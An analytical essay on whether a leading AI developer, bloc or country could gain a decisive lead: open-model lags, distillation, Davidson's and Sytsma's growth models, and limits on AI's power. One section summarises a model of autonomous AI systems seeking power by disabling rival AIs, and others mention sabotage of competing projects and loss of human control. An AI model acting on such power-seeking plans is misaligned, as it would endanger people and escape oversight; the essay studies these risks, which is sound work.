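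Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the gap between open and closed models widens and narrows in cycles. A closed developer introduces a new kind of ability and pulls ahead, and then others work out how it did so. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the era of AI agents. On their benchmarks, catching up has taken about half as long in each new era. But these times are only for matching the first model of each era. OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a model every 51 days on average in the current era, so an open model that matches one from five months ago may already be several releases behind.

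Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that open models were consistently about six months behind those of the leading American companies, and he expected the gap to stay between six and nine months. He was surprised that it was so small, given how much more compute and data those companies have. According to Epoch AI, the gap between Chinese and American models has varied more, ranging from four to fourteen months since 2023 and averaging seven.

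China's lag could soon lengthen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in Asia and American developers have made their models harder to copy. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka puts only three months behind, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. We would expect even a short lag to produce a large gap in scores when the frontier moves quickly, although the index had also recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

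The leading closed developers are much closer together. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of an OpenAI model released in November, notes that Fable 5.2 leads the same index only at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, the top models tie at 62. These scores cover only released models, and a company's unreleased models can be much better than the ones it sells. GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

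Progress has sped up over the past year, at least at Anthropic, but it isn't clear that followers are fewer months behind than before. By Kokotajlo's corrected argument, we would expect shorter delays if nearly all progress were public. So far developers look more like the two cars without the wind, although this is weak evidence because there are only a few estimates and they use different methods. Followers may also be keeping up partly by learning from the models that leaders release. If so, we can't infer much from today's delays about what would happen if leaders released less.

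### Can a follower build on the leader's work?

Parker Whitfill, one of the two researchers who estimated r, has pointed out an advantage of coming second. Suppose a leader uses its sixth model to build a seventh, and the seventh to build an eighth. Once the eighth is on sale, a rival can use it to build a ninth without having paid to develop the seventh or eighth. Self-improvement would then help anyone with access to the best model.

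Followers already use distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, considers whether this could keep a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute competitive. A gap that large is realistic, as Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Ho guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Much smaller distilled models also lose a good deal of ability. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition test, while a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

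Followers can also reconstruct a leader's methods or hire people who know them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But leaders do the same, and even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. Ho concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though a large breakthrough in methods could change this.

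Less compute becomes a bigger handicap once AI does the research. In the growth equation, k equals δC^λ, so a developer with less compute has a smaller k. If λ is 1, a rival with the same software as the leader but a tenth of its compute needs ten times as long to make the same progress. When the leader is a year from the asymptote, this rival is ten years from it, or a little over three years if λ is 0.5. Unless the rival can copy the leader, it falls further behind in months as well as in capability. The four-month estimate of a follower's future delay could therefore be too low as well as too high.

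The usual reply to Whitfill is that a leader would not sell its best model. It could keep that model for its own research and sell a weaker model, a model that excels at a narrow range of tasks, or products that its AI has designed. It could also limit how much outsiders use the model, which might stop them from running thousands of AI researchers on it. OpenAI already hides the full reasoning of its models so that competitors cannot train on it, and Anthropic announced new defences against distillation in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

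However, a developer that withholds a model gives up revenue. In response to Kokotajlo's 2019 argument, Christiano objected that developers need chips, energy and other inputs from the rest of the economy. A developer that sold its innovations could buy far more of these inputs than one that kept them in house, he argued, and so would progress faster. This objection is weaker if a company can sell a service without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine, or if investors or a government will fund the company while it sells little.

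Kokotajlo also expects leaks and spying to decline once AI replaces human researchers. A rival can bribe, recruit or hire away an employee, but an AI company may eventually have no employees who know its most important secrets. Any people still involved in copying would work at human speed, so if they need several months to take apart a new product and reproduce it, the product may be obsolete by the time they finish. A rival with capable AI could copy much faster, since clues make a technology easier to reproduce than to invent. But if its AI were six months behind during a very fast takeoff, it would probably still copy more slowly than the leader invented.

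A rival might instead steal the leader's model weights, the numbers that training produces and a developer needs to run the model. One successful theft would eliminate the leader's advantage in that model, however large it was. The thief would still need enough chips to use the model well, and would fall behind again if the leader improved it faster.

### When a lead is enough to win

Even a lasting lead need not produce a single winner. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a paper on what they call the polarity problem, model a contest between AI systems that act on their own to gain power. In the simplest version, the first system tries to disable the second as soon as it can, and the second tries to prepare a defence in time. The second system begins takeoff later, by an interval that they call the lag, and both take equally long over it. The first system wins alone if:

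takeoff time + attack time < lag + takeoff time + defence time

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels out:

attack time < lag + defence time

The speed of takeoff therefore makes no difference to the number of winners in this model. The lag favours the attacker, because the second system starts preparing its defence later and has to make up the whole lag before the attack is ready. A system four months behind would survive only if an attack took more than four months longer to prepare than a defence, while a system two weeks behind would need a difference of just over two weeks.

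Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give examples of how much the answer depends on these times. Their numbers can be read as days. If the lag averages 60 days, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3, the first system is almost certain to win. If the lag averages 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3, its chance of winning is about 0.3%. They think attacks will fairly likely take less time to prepare than defences, at least in computer security. If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in the same software, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. A defender with enough resources to find nearly all the flaws would do much better.

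Takeoff speed may still affect the result through attack time. A system that becomes far more capable before its rival catches up might need only days to prepare an attack that would otherwise have taken months. The simple model also ignores the size of the capability gap, so if all the times are the same, a leader 17 times as capable as its rival has no better chance of winning than one 1.3 times as capable. This is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree with Bostrom's example of the six-month lead, in which the leader wins because takeoff accelerates towards the end. They accept that the course of takeoff would matter if the odds of victory depended on relative capability.

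In a more realistic version, each system decides whether to attack. Suppose the leader values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 10 and a failed attack at 0. It will attack if it thinks its chance of success is above 10%. If retaliation would lower the value of a failed attack to −100, that threshold rises to 55%. The prospect of retaliation or lost trade could therefore preserve a balance even when the leader would probably win. A company whose staff control its AI might have other reasons not to attack, such as the law.

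The simple model also leaves out bargaining. The weaker system could offer concessions in return for peace, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that this would work, because the stronger system could accept the concessions and attack later. They acknowledge that large gains from trade might give the stronger system a reason to keep the agreement.

Having more competitors also makes a single winner less likely. The leader has to beat every rival before any of them can defend itself, while dividing its resources between several attacks. If it had a 92% chance of beating each of five rivals, and the outcomes were independent, it would beat all five about 66% of the time. The chance could be higher if the rivals shared weaknesses.

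Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that uncertainty about who is ahead also favours defence. A system that might be second has less reason to expect its own attack to succeed and more reason to fear being attacked. Secrecy helps a leading developer keep its advantage, but if its rivals are equally secretive, the leader may not know that it is ahead, which could discourage it from attacking.

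## Could one country outgrow all the others?

A country might also come to dominate the rest without attacking anyone, by growing faster for long enough. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson tentatively concludes that the country with the best AI probably could outgrow everyone else, but only if it made a determined effort to keep its technology from spreading. He considers only the economics and sets aside the possibility that rivals would use force to stop it.

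### Why size would start to matter

At present, a large economy doesn't grow at a faster rate than a small one just because it is large. If American output is eight times Britain's and both grow by the same percentage every year, the ratio will still be eight to one in a century.

Davidson expects this to change if AI and robots can do all human work. A country could then use its output to build more chips and robots, which would produce still more output. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) argues that a similar loop operated for most of history, when higher output supported more people, who had more ideas for raising output. World economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. The loop broke around 1880, when people in the richest countries began having fewer children as they grew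 richer. Output per person in those countries has since grown steadily at about 2% a year.

AI workers could restore the loop. Davidson concluded that growth above 30% a year by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. Most economists expect much slower growth. In a survey he cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average below 5% a year until 2100, although the survey didn't mention advanced AI.

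To show how accelerating growth would affect each country's share of the world economy, Davidson uses this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose the growth equation for software with p = 2 applies to a whole economy, so that dY/dt = kY², where Y is a country's output, t is time and k is a constant. The solution is Y = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is output at the start. The growth rate is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If one country starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%, the larger country's share is 67% halfway to its asymptote, the time at which the formula makes its output infinite. Its share reaches 86% when 90% of that time has passed, and 98% when 99% has passed. By then the smaller country has almost tripled its output, but its share of the total is shrinking towards zero.

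As with software, no economy will reach infinite output. Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of it. He thinks the most advanced technology possible might allow output to double within weeks.

### More than half of world output

The equation treats each country as if it grew alone. But countries that trade benefit from one another's growth, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson therefore limits his claim to a country or bloc that already produces more than half of world output.

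Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output through its lead in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, because eight times the current American share of a quarter would be 200%. That ratio is now 1 to 3 and would become 8 to 3, or 73% of the total. However, Britain started from a very small share and never came close to producing half of world output. Its rise shows that a new technology can multiply a country's share, but it is weak evidence that one country can produce more than half. A bloc would have an easier start, because the United States and its allies already produce more than that.

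Even a country with most of the world's output depends on others. The Dutch company ASML, for example, has a near-monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines that the United States, with more than half of world output, suddenly stops trading and every country's output falls by two-thirds. The American share would stay the same, so the United States could still outgrow the rest. If economies were doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. It could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

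This reply depends on everyone losing the same share of their output. If the United States began with 60% of world output, and its output fell to a third of its earlier level while everyone else's fell to half, it would have 50% of world output and no advantage. Important suppliers could also demand a large part of the gains. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson suggests that ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leading AI company, wait six months and work with the second-placed company instead. Kokotajlo replies that a company with superintelligent AI could buy ASML, steal its data, or pay its suppliers to help build rival machines. A country with more than half of world output could still outgrow the rest if it accepted a temporary loss, but the size of that loss would depend on how quickly it could replace what others make.

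### Keeping technology at home

Davidson is most persuaded by the objection that technology spreads to other countries. Followers can adopt what the leader had to invent, which helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century. To keep its technology from spreading, the leader would have to stop its own companies from selling many of their best products abroad.

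American AI companies would have strong reasons to sell their services abroad. AI can supply expertise, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. Competing American AI companies would want to advise German manufacturers, for example, who would then build new robots in Germany. If those robots built more robots, they would probably do so in Germany too, and the German government could tax the factories even if American companies took much of the profit. A ban on such sales would make the United States poorer in the short run and might send customers to Chinese AI companies.

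Davidson can imagine two groups making the effort anyway. A small group that had seized power in the United States might use obedient AI to control trade. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their existing controls on chip exports. China could lead a similar bloc if it had the best AI.

Kokotajlo thinks a fast takeoff could make a ban unnecessary, because rivals would copy too slowly to keep up. He thinks a six-month lead might let even a country as small as Israel outgrow the rest of the world, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson agrees that a leader could succeed if it acquired more than half of the world's useful physical capital, such as factories and robots, before others caught up in software.

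Whether one country could outgrow all the others depends mainly on how fast factories and robots can multiply. If everyone else's capital stayed the same, a country with a quarter of the total would have to triple its own to match the rest of the world combined. To do that in six months, it would need to double its capital about every four months. A country starting with 1% would need to double its capital about every four weeks. Davidson estimates that soon after AI can do all human work, the doubling time will be about a year. At that rate, a country starting with 25% would have only 32% after six months. He and Kokotajlo both put the chance of a much faster path, in which superintelligent AI develops something like self-replicating nanotechnology in under three months, at more than 5%.

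A company would need to grow even faster than a country. Davidson supposes that one company has a monopoly on the best AI and uses it to acquire $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company then had nine months before losing its monopoly, its capital would have to double about every month to overtake the rest of the world, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson thinks this is unlikely but more plausible if the company has just gone through a software intelligence explosion. A company would also find it easier than a country to avoid sales that helped its rivals.

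The last objection is that a bloc formed to exclude others would set a precedent for excluding some of its own members. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of the economy. If 51 of them can exclude and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to their 25 partners. People who saw this coming might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, that AI might help its members make binding promises, and that a national government could stop part of its own country from breaking away.

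A single country therefore has little reason to fear the precedent, but a bloc of allies might have good reason to. The United States produces a quarter of world output, which could be close to half the output of an American-led bloc. Once the bloc had outgrown the rest of the world, the United States might need to grow only slightly faster than its allies to outgrow them as well.

### Unclaimed resources in space

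An economic lead could also be temporary. When the leader reaches the limits of technology, its growth will slow and others can catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could keep its lead by taking resources that nobody yet owns, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, its rivals could later match its technology and still have, together, only a ninth of its resources.

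It is harder to see how space would make a country dominant if it wasn't already. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries realised what they stood to lose. Its share would grow only if the first countries to arrive could take much more than their share of world output, and Davidson leaves open whether they could. Taking resources in space also fits less well with his idea of a country becoming dominant without breaking international norms, because the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming territory there.

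### A lead that feeds on itself

Davidson's equation starts with total output, so it leaves out how better AI makes an economy larger. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models this process for RAND. A decisive economic advantage is an economic lead that reinforces itself until rivals cannot restore the balance without a large shock. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it doesn't imply that the leader could dominate others politically or by force.

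The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and three gaps between them. The technology gap, x, is the difference in how good their AI is. The deployment gap, z, is the difference in how widely they use it. The hardware gap, h, is the difference in the chips, data centres and energy available to run it. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means equality, 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. After any initial head start has faded, the gaps change as follows (the letters differ from Sytsma's, some of which already have other meanings in the growth equation):

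dx/dt = s₁x + b·min(z, h)

dz/dt = s₂z + cx − q·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = s₃h + my

The terms with s describe how each gap would change on its own. A negative value means the gap closes as the follower copies the leader, and at −0.14 it halves about every five years. Only s₁ can be positive. If it is, better AI speeds up AI research enough to widen the leader's advantage, which is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion.

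The other terms describe how the gaps affect one another. Developers learn from seeing their AI used, so wider deployment improves technology (b), and better technology encourages wider deployment (c). If deployment runs ahead of hardware, the hardware shortage slows deployment (q). The income gap is y, and a richer bloc can invest more in hardware (m).

Sytsma distinguishes four cases, according to whether hardware is scarce and whether investment responds quickly to higher productivity. When hardware is plentiful and investment is fast, the gaps in technology and deployment can widen each other, even though each would close by itself. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel, and it occurs if bc is greater than s₁s₂. If s₁ and s₂ are both −0.2, for example, values of b and c slightly above 0.2 are enough.

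When hardware is scarce but investment is fast, the main feedback loop runs through income. The leader's higher income pays for more hardware, which lets it use more AI, learn more and earn still more. If s₁ is negative, the lead grows when bm is greater than s₁(s₃ + m). Scarce hardware slows the leader, but it can also protect its lead, because the follower has less money to overcome the same shortage.

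When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but doesn't change whether the technology and deployment gaps grow. When hardware is scarce, investment, hardware, deployment and technology all affect one another after delays, and the lead grows if they reinforce one another faster than the follower catches up.

Sytsma illustrates the model with four sets of values. In each, the leader has the same head start in all three areas for six months.

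| Archetype | s₁ | Learning from use (b) | Effect of technology on use (c) | Reinvestment (m) | Result over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | The follower soon catches up |
| Intelligence explosion | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | All gaps grow rapidly |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | The income gap becomes about as large as in the explosion |
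| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | The leader stays ahead by a limited amount |

In the flywheel case, a country could pull far ahead even while its technology leaked quickly to its rival, but only if b and c were near the top of the range that Sytsma considers. The stable gap depends on scarce hardware. Its s₁ and s₂ are both −0.15, so s₁s₂ is only 0.0225, while bc is 0.08. Because bc is larger, the lead would keep growing if hardware were plentiful.

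### How often a lead became decisive

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The initial head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment was fast in half the runs and slow in the rest. Each run covered 20 years. The main test was whether the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. At that point, a leader spending a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire income.

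About half of the runs reached a hundredfold gap. The proportion ranged from 39%, with a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62%, with a two-year head start and fast investment. In about a fifth of runs, the two blocs converged. In the rest, the lead was self-reinforcing, so it can count as decisive in this model, but it grew slowly. After 20 years, the leader's income in those runs was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

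Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 involved an intelligence explosion. Of the other 82, the loop through income and hardware drove 80 and the development flywheel drove two. The flywheel rarely produced a gap that large because growing deployment usually ran into a shortage of hardware. Sytsma's summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one, although some explosions took only three years.

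Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient for a decisive economic advantage but not necessary. In the model, a positive s₁ makes the lead grow in all four cases, given the ranges Sytsma chose for the other values. The range for s₁ runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have a positive s₁ if every value in that range is equally likely. Nearly 80% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap within 20 years. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without an explosion, only about 5% did, and more than half converged.

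The overall figure of one half is weak evidence of how likely such a gap is in reality, because it depends heavily on the range for s₁. To set the top of that range, Sytsma assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for the quality of a country's technology, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the gain after others had copied the rest. There is little evidence for the last number. If the leader kept only a tenth, the same calculation would give a maximum of about 0.21 instead of 0.5, and about 41% of runs would have an explosion instead of 63%. Sytsma also had no historical data to estimate b and c from, and let both vary from 0 to 1.

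### What the follower could do

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could use either of two policies to prevent a hundredfold gap after the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. Full-stack denial combines controls on advanced chips with restrictions on supply chains and infrastructure, which slows the leader's research and makes its hardware harder to expand. Ecosystem containment uses common standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other countries.

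| Policy at a fivefold income gap | Hundredfold gap avoided, with an explosion | Hundredfold gap avoided, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Earlier action helped most when there was an explosion. In those cases, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about 25% of the time if the follower used it early, and 12% of the time if the follower waited until the gap was fivefold. Where denial failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by only about a year.

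Sytsma concludes that, in general, acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results without an explosion fit this less well. Strong denial worked almost equally well at a range of early starting points, while weak denial at a fivefold gap failed in 70% of cases. The policies also did poorly against explosions partly because Sytsma assumes they have small effects. Even strong denial lowers s₁ by only 0.06, whereas the average positive value in Sytsma's range is 0.25. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would work better, but the follower might not have one. Today, the power to restrict other countries' access to advanced chips lies mainly with the United States, the current leader.

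The model leaves out much that could change these results. It has no third countries, alliances or explicit trade, so it can't test Davidson's claim that a bloc needs more than half of world output. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, but finds that a decisive advantage is still possible without this assumption. The feedback through deployment is weaker, though, while human work still matters. The model also assumes that people keep control of their AI. If they lost control, a growing income gap between two countries might be a poor guide to who held power.

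### A second Great Divergence?

The Great Divergence is historians' term for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could cause another. The Council mostly leaves aside AI that can do everything people can, but it cites a model by Robin Hanson in which such AI would raise economic growth to at least 45% a year.

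Forecasts for more limited AI range from a total gain of about 1% of American output over ten years to one of 45%. Even if American output rose by 45% and nobody else gained anything, the United States' share of world output would rise from 25% to only about 33%, which is still short of half. Davidson's argument therefore depends on AI that replaces most human labour and makes growth accelerate.

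The United States already has a much larger lead in the inputs to AI. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China, although the Chinese government was expected to spend another $56 billion in 2025. In May 2025 the United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to a dataset that covers only 10% to 20% of the total. Its lead in what AI can do was much smaller. The Council of Economic Advisers cites a Microsoft report in which seven countries had models among the world's top 200, and the last of them, Israel, was only 11 months behind the United States.

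Use of AI has spread further. The United States accounted for 19% of visits to ChatGPT, and middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024. The poorest countries accounted for less than 1%, partly because many people there lack electricity. So far, AI seems more likely to leave the poorest countries behind than to put one rich country ahead of all the others.

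American policy also differs from the closed strategy a country would need to outgrow everyone else. The Trump administration hopes to achieve dominance partly by exporting American technology. The European Union has agreed to buy $40 billion of American AI chips, and the United Arab Emirates is building data centres with OpenAI and Nvidia. But the United States restricts chip exports to China, and it has formed a partnership on AI supply chains, Pax Silica, with countries such as Japan and Qatar. This combination is closer to Davidson's trading bloc than to a single country growing alone, and it gives America's partners some of the hardware they would need to keep up.

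## Are there ceilings that let rivals catch up or hold out?

A leader's advantage could stop growing in two ways. The leader's AI might stop improving, so that followers eventually reach the same level. Or the AI might keep improving without giving the leader much more power. Noughts and crosses is an extreme example of the second case. A superintelligent player can't beat a careful ten-year-old, because anyone who plays correctly can force a draw.

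### How far AI could improve

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate how much AI could improve over about ten years. They think the largest training runs could use 10,000 times as much computation before developers run into electricity shortages and other limits. The table gives their estimates with and without a software feedback loop.

| | Recent growth per year | Ten-year total without a software loop | Ten-year total with a software loop |
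|---|---|---|---|
| Computation for training | 4.5× | 10,000× | 10,000× |
| Efficiency of training software | 3× | 1,000× | 1,000,000,000× |
| Computation for running models | 2.5× | 10,000× | 10,000× |

The loop therefore adds a factor of a million. To judge whether software could improve that much, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare AI with the human brain, which performs perhaps 10²⁴ calculations while learning everything an adult knows. A future model might need 10²⁹ to become equally capable, in which case software could become 100,000 times as efficient before it matched the brain. They expect the limit to be higher, partly because a brain could use roughly 10,000 times as much data as a person encounters in a lifetime.

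The comparison is rough because evolution did some of the brain's training in advance, so a lifetime of learning understates what it took to produce an adult mind. A software loop might also run out of improvements long before reaching the physical limit. A millionfold gain is about 20 doublings, so if the loop were equally likely to stop at any point along the way, we would expect about ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain. That would be enough for the 350-fold gain that a tenfold acceleration requires on Ho and Whitfill's average estimates, but not for the far larger gain needed if returns to research are only slightly above 1.

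### After the leader levels off

A follower four months behind would reach the same ceiling four months after the leader, if it could keep the same pace. Suppose software efficiency doubles every two weeks. When the leader levels off, its software is about 400 times as efficient as the follower's. Two months later it is about 20 times as efficient, and after four months the two are equal. Any difference in chips would remain, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could still run only a tenth as many AI workers.

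The more the leader can do in those four months, the less the ceiling helps the follower. An attack that takes a few weeks to prepare would come too early for the ceiling to matter. The leader's physical capital would grow by only 26% in four months if it doubled every year, but it would grow to 16 times its size if it doubled every month.

Davidson and Kokotajlo have debated whether trailing countries would catch up. Davidson expects that once a software explosion ended, a country such as Germany would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If factories and robots still needed many years to multiply, Germany would have time to catch up in those too. Kokotajlo agrees that this could happen if the software explosion ended well before the industrial explosion began, but he expects the two to overlap. In that case, the leader might already own most of the capital that mattered for further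 growth by the time followers had made up a six-month lag in software.

In Kokotajlo's example, Israel has a six-month lead, and its factories would already be producing advanced robots while American companies were still converting their first factories to make them. But he concedes that a country with 5% of the world's compute probably couldn't keep such a lead, because the United States would use its far larger supply to catch up.

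Davidson finds it more plausible that capital would double in under three months if the software explosion comes later, after ordinary progress has produced better robots. He thinks Kokotajlo's best argument is that the leader might sabotage other AI projects. Sabotage could stretch a lead of a few months into years, and followers might never reach the ceiling.

### Forecasting and persuasion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they question how much power this will bring. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have far more of it than their distant ancestors, although their brains are much the same, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those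 tools and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who work with it.

They also argue that many important tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning that chance affects the outcome so much that nobody could do much better than a skilled person already does. They therefore predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams and have simple software. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

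AI has since caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events, on a leading test called ForecastBench. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). The forecasting company Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human predictions date from 2024, so the superforecasters had no chance to improve as the AI systems did. This objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus Cup, where people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. An AI won it for the first time in September 2026, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

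These results are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because we would expect parity if skilled people were already close to the limit. AI would have to do much better than people to refute it. Dominus (2026, *The Copier Line*) analysed the ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets, where the price reflects traders' combined estimate of an event's probability, and found that no forecaster, human or AI, had reliably beaten the price. However, a developer at the AI forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. It is hard to tell how much of that was skill, since the most successful of many traders will usually also have been lucky.

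A government dealing with a rival needs to know what would happen if it took a particular action, such as cutting off the rival's supply of chips. AI seems weaker at such conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still behind superforecasters at conditional forecasting.

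The results on persuasion are harder to reconcile with a low ceiling. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then tested newer models against professional canvassers and world-championship debaters in experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. AI was reliably more persuasive, even though the human experts could choose their topics, research them in advance and win bonuses of £1,000. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

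AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much information it can supply quickly. After practising against the AI, experts could match it only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human writing speed and message length. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human slowness matters in few tasks outside games such as chess. But their prediction about persuasion concerned getting people to act against their own interests, and they had already discounted tests that use charitable donations because people often give willingly.

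AI's success at persuasion in experiments may not carry over to politics. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of superhuman persuasion outside experiments, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the same models. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI probably doesn't out-persuade professionals outside the lab. Study participants agree to have the conversation, while voters can ignore a message or hear the other side's. However, a leading developer might need to influence only a few ministers or generals, and studies of the general public provide little evidence about whether AI could do that.

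*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, compares their view with an old belief about chess. After Garry Kasparov lost to a computer in 1997, he promoted the idea that a person and a computer together could beat any computer alone. By about 2013, the person added nothing. Even if people with AI always do better than AI alone, a leader whose people have better AI may still defeat a follower whose people have worse AI. A follower can therefore rely on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument only in tasks where better AI adds little. Their analysis also excludes military AI, where a capability gap might matter most to a weaker state.

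### Material and political limits

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that a shortage of intelligence isn't the main limit on economic growth. He points out that engineers already know how to build a good municipal water system, but many poor cities lack one because residents don't want to pay higher charges, workers fear for their jobs, and finance ministers have other priorities. In some places armed gangs profit from selling water. He writes that a superintelligent machine could understand these obstacles but would have no way of overcoming them. He also expects land, water and energy to run short, and thinks new products will still need repeated physical trials.

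The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related argument, that any intelligent system is limited by knowledge it can gain only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the writer Scott Alexander answers that newer models are plainly more intelligent than older ones and will at some point surpass people. This is a good reply to someone who doubts that AI can become superhuman, but a superhuman chemist might still have to wait for experimental results.

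Recent successes in mathematics and cryptography show that AI can go well beyond people in some kinds of intellectual work. The blogger Zvi reported in *AI #189* that OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open math problems in October 2026, using an average of about three hours of computing on each. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its Mythos Preview model and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures that experts had examined for two years. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys.

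These results count against the idea that few intellectual tasks leave much room above human ability. But theorems don't depend on chance, so the results aren't evidence about irreducible error. The models also didn't have to build anything or get anyone's consent, and people or computers can check the answers. Cryptography matters more directly to power, because a country that breaks a rival's codes can read the rival's plans. But nobody was using HAWK yet, and its designers withdrew it the next day. Defenders can also use AI to find weak codes before relying on them.

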